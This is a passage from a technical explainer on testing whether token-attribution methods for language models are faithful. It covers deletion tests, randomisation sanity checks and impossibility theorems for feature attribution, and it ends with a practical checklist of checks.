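Most of Noiser's lead comes from soft comprehensiveness. On the factual prompts, occlusion had higher soft sufficiency than Noiser on five of the six models, though sometimes by a tiny margin. On LongRA, Noiser's soft sufficiency for one Qwen2 model was worse than random and the lowest of all ten methods.

The LongRA average also needs checking. For eight of the ten methods, the scores for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models are identical to four decimal places. Two different models would not produce such a match, so one column was probably copied by mistake.

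The methods are hard to rank across papers because each paper compares against a different set of methods. ReAGent's main comparison leaves out plain occlusion, the simplest method that changes the input. Noiser's includes occlusion but leaves out ReAGent. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* includes ReAGent but neither Noiser nor plain occlusion. Since the models and random baselines also differ, ReAGent's 5.402 and Noiser's 5.07 on LongRA are not comparable.

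### Does the test measure the explanation or the damage?

All these tests corrupt the input, so, like perturbation methods, they may measure how the model reacts to unnatural text. Zhao and Aletras doubt that a model processes a corrupted sentence the same way it processes the original. Their soft masking removes less information than deletion does, but an embedding with 40% of its numbers set to zero still doesn't correspond to any word.

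Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence as the effect of removal, so a removal test measures exactly what the scores are supposed to predict. This definition is consistent and suits someone deciding which documents to drop from a prompt, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know how the model processed the intact prompt.

Another answer is to change the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a stated family of changes within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for those changes. For masking, training must have included masked contexts. The definition is useful because it makes the tolerance and the permitted changes explicit, but most models in use do not meet the second condition.

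Removing tokens in random order also damages the text, so comparing against it partly controls for the strangeness of the text that remains. If removing the five top-ranked tokens lowers the output's probability much more than removing five random ones, strangeness alone is unlikely to be the reason. It could still contribute, since deleting a verb may disrupt a sentence more than deleting an adjective.

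Removal tests can also favour methods that work by removal. Occlusion gives its top score to the token whose removal lowers the answer's probability most. If the test removes tokens in the same way, no other method can beat occlusion at the first step. Noiser, which adds noise to embeddings, may have a similar advantage on tests that delete parts of embeddings. On the factual prompts, Noiser still scored 1.21 when it chose the noise level at random, about twice the best rival's score, so its careful choice of noise level cannot explain most of its lead.

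The measure of change can introduce the same kind of bias. Rezaee and colleagues compared generated text with the original sentence using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Methods that look for matching words did well, which they attribute to overlapping vocabulary. Testing a method with a different kind of change than it uses reduces the problem. For example, an analyst can test occlusion scores with natural replacements and ReAGent's scores with deletion.

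### When methods disagree

Zhao and Aletras cite earlier work in which attribution methods gave conflicting explanations for the same model and input, and no method was consistently the most faithful. Some of these conflicts are harmless because the methods measure different things. For instance, the occlusion scores for "doctor" and "patient" can differ from their Shapley values, and both sets of scores can be correct.

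*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some disagreement is unavoidable when features are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same information. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof uses the Rashomon property, which is that equally good models can rely on different features. Suppose one trained model relies on "doctor" and an equally good one on "patient". A ranking that stays the same for both is wrong about one of them, unless it ties the two words, which makes it incomplete. The paper also formalises the proof in Lean, a proof checker.

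Whether a ranking holds for other models matters most for claims about models in general, or about a system that its developer will retrain. Someone explaining one answer from one fixed model does not need it to. Redundant words are still worth testing together, because their relative ranking may provide little information about the prompt.

If two methods explain the same score but disagree, it is better to test the tokens on which they disagree, by removing or replacing them, than to average the two results, because one method may be wrong.

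### Randomisation checks

Deletion tests compare rankings for one model. Randomisation checks show whether an attribution method depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two of them:

- **Randomise the weights.** Replace what the model has learned with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recompute the map. It should change substantially.
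- **Randomise the training labels.** Train the same kind of model on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, and compare its maps with those of the properly trained model.

For example, the gradient explanation of the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights must change the explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones. Maps made from plain gradients changed, as they should, but a variant called guided backpropagation kept producing nearly the same map. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

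Integrated Gradients and input times gradient gave mixed results when several blocks of layers were randomised. The outline of a bird was still visible in the maps, but the rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero when signs were included and stayed high when they were ignored. Both methods multiply by the input, so its outline appears in the maps whatever the model does. Text plots may have a similar problem if some tokens have unusually large embeddings, and discarding signs would make it harder to notice.

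The test result also depends on how the maps are compared. Rankings are a better comparison than cosine similarity, because smooth maps without negative values can have a high cosine even when their rankings have nothing in common. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which studies a medical image model, one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 between its versions before and after randomisation, apparently a clear failure. But the top 10% of image patches in the two versions overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

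Researchers have questioned how general the checks are. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data and the task. Guided backpropagation passed on images built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) extended the checks to text classifiers and noted that the outcome also depends on how the new random weights are drawn.

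The weight check is easy to adapt to a text generator. The analyst keeps the prompt and the original answer, randomises the last layer, then the last two and so on, and recomputes the scores each time. Keeping the original answer is essential because a randomised model would write nonsense. The label check would require retraining the language model, which is rarely practical.

Some text methods would do poorly on a randomisation test. VISTA never uses the language model, so randomising the model cannot change its map. Much of attention rollout's bias toward early tokens could also remain after randomisation.

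Passing both checks is only a minimum requirement because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, an uninformative method can also pass them. For example, a program that assigns new random scores every time would pass easily.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) raises a more fundamental objection. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have by itself.

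A model with one input x, a baseline of 0 and a real input of 1 shows the problem. Completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0), the change in output from the baseline. All three functions below start at 0, but they behave differently near x = 1.

| Function | Score of x | Effect of raising x slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 1 at x = 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling | 1 | Output falls |
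| Rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls to 0 at x = 1 and keeps falling | 0 | Output falls |

A positive score doesn't mean that raising the input raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the input has no effect.

The theorem makes this general. Suppose a user wants to tell from a feature's score which of two ways the model behaves near the real input. Specificity is the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

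specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem has three conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its real value, as embeddings can.
- The baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is interested in.
- The possible models include functions made of straight pieces with bends between them, as ordinary neural networks do.

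The plain gradient is not a complete method, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attribution scores might be more reliable on trained models. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attribution scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the tabular datasets, but no method did on the image datasets. The experiments included no language models.

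### How far the theorem applies to text

Many methods used for text are not both complete and linear, so the theorem does not cover them. It proves nothing either way about occlusion, ReAGent or attention rollout. Nguyen notes that it also does not cover Integrated Gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, where completeness fails. The method loses a useful property there, and falling outside the theorem does not guarantee that its results are faithful.

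The more important reply is that the theorem covers only changes that stop short of the baseline, such as a slightly higher income in a loan application. Someone explaining a prompt usually wants to know what happens when a word is removed, which the theorem doesn't cover if the baseline represents the missing word.

Integrated Gradients can still assign importance incorrectly. In the earlier example, where the output is the smaller of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, it gives x₂ no importance, yet setting x₂ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

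Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on a precise question and then querying the model directly. They calculate how many queries this takes when the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input. To detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ, n random queries have a sensitivity of

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%. For ten features that vary together, about 20,000 queries are needed to exceed 90%. Direct queries are therefore practical for checking one suspicious word but not for exploring every combination in a prompt. Importance scores can help choose which words to check.

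### A practical order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, and a failure early on can save the later ones.

1. **Measure the room for a difference.** Score the original answer with the full prompt and with the eligible tokens removed. If the two values are close, the prompt as a whole has little net effect, and no ranking of its tokens will produce an impressive curve.
2. **Run deletion and insertion.** Use the score that the method explained, and compare the ranking with at least five random orders. For the top ten tokens, deletion takes 61 forward passes: one for the full prompt and ten for each of the six orders. Occlusion is a useful additional rival.
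3. **Change the text in another way.** If the ranking does well with deletion but not with natural replacements, the result may depend on the damage to the text.
4. **Randomise the weights.** This needs doing once for each combination of method and model, on a sample of prompts. Compare the signed rankings, and reject the method if they barely change.
5. **Run a method that works differently.** A gradient method and a perturbation method are a better pair than two gradient methods. Agreement is only mild support, since both can share a weakness, but disagreement shows which tokens need attention.
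6. **Test the claim itself.** If the conclusion is that a date caused a false statement, replace the date with several others, keep everything else the same, and re-score the statement. If its probability hardly moves, drop the claim, however good the curves were.
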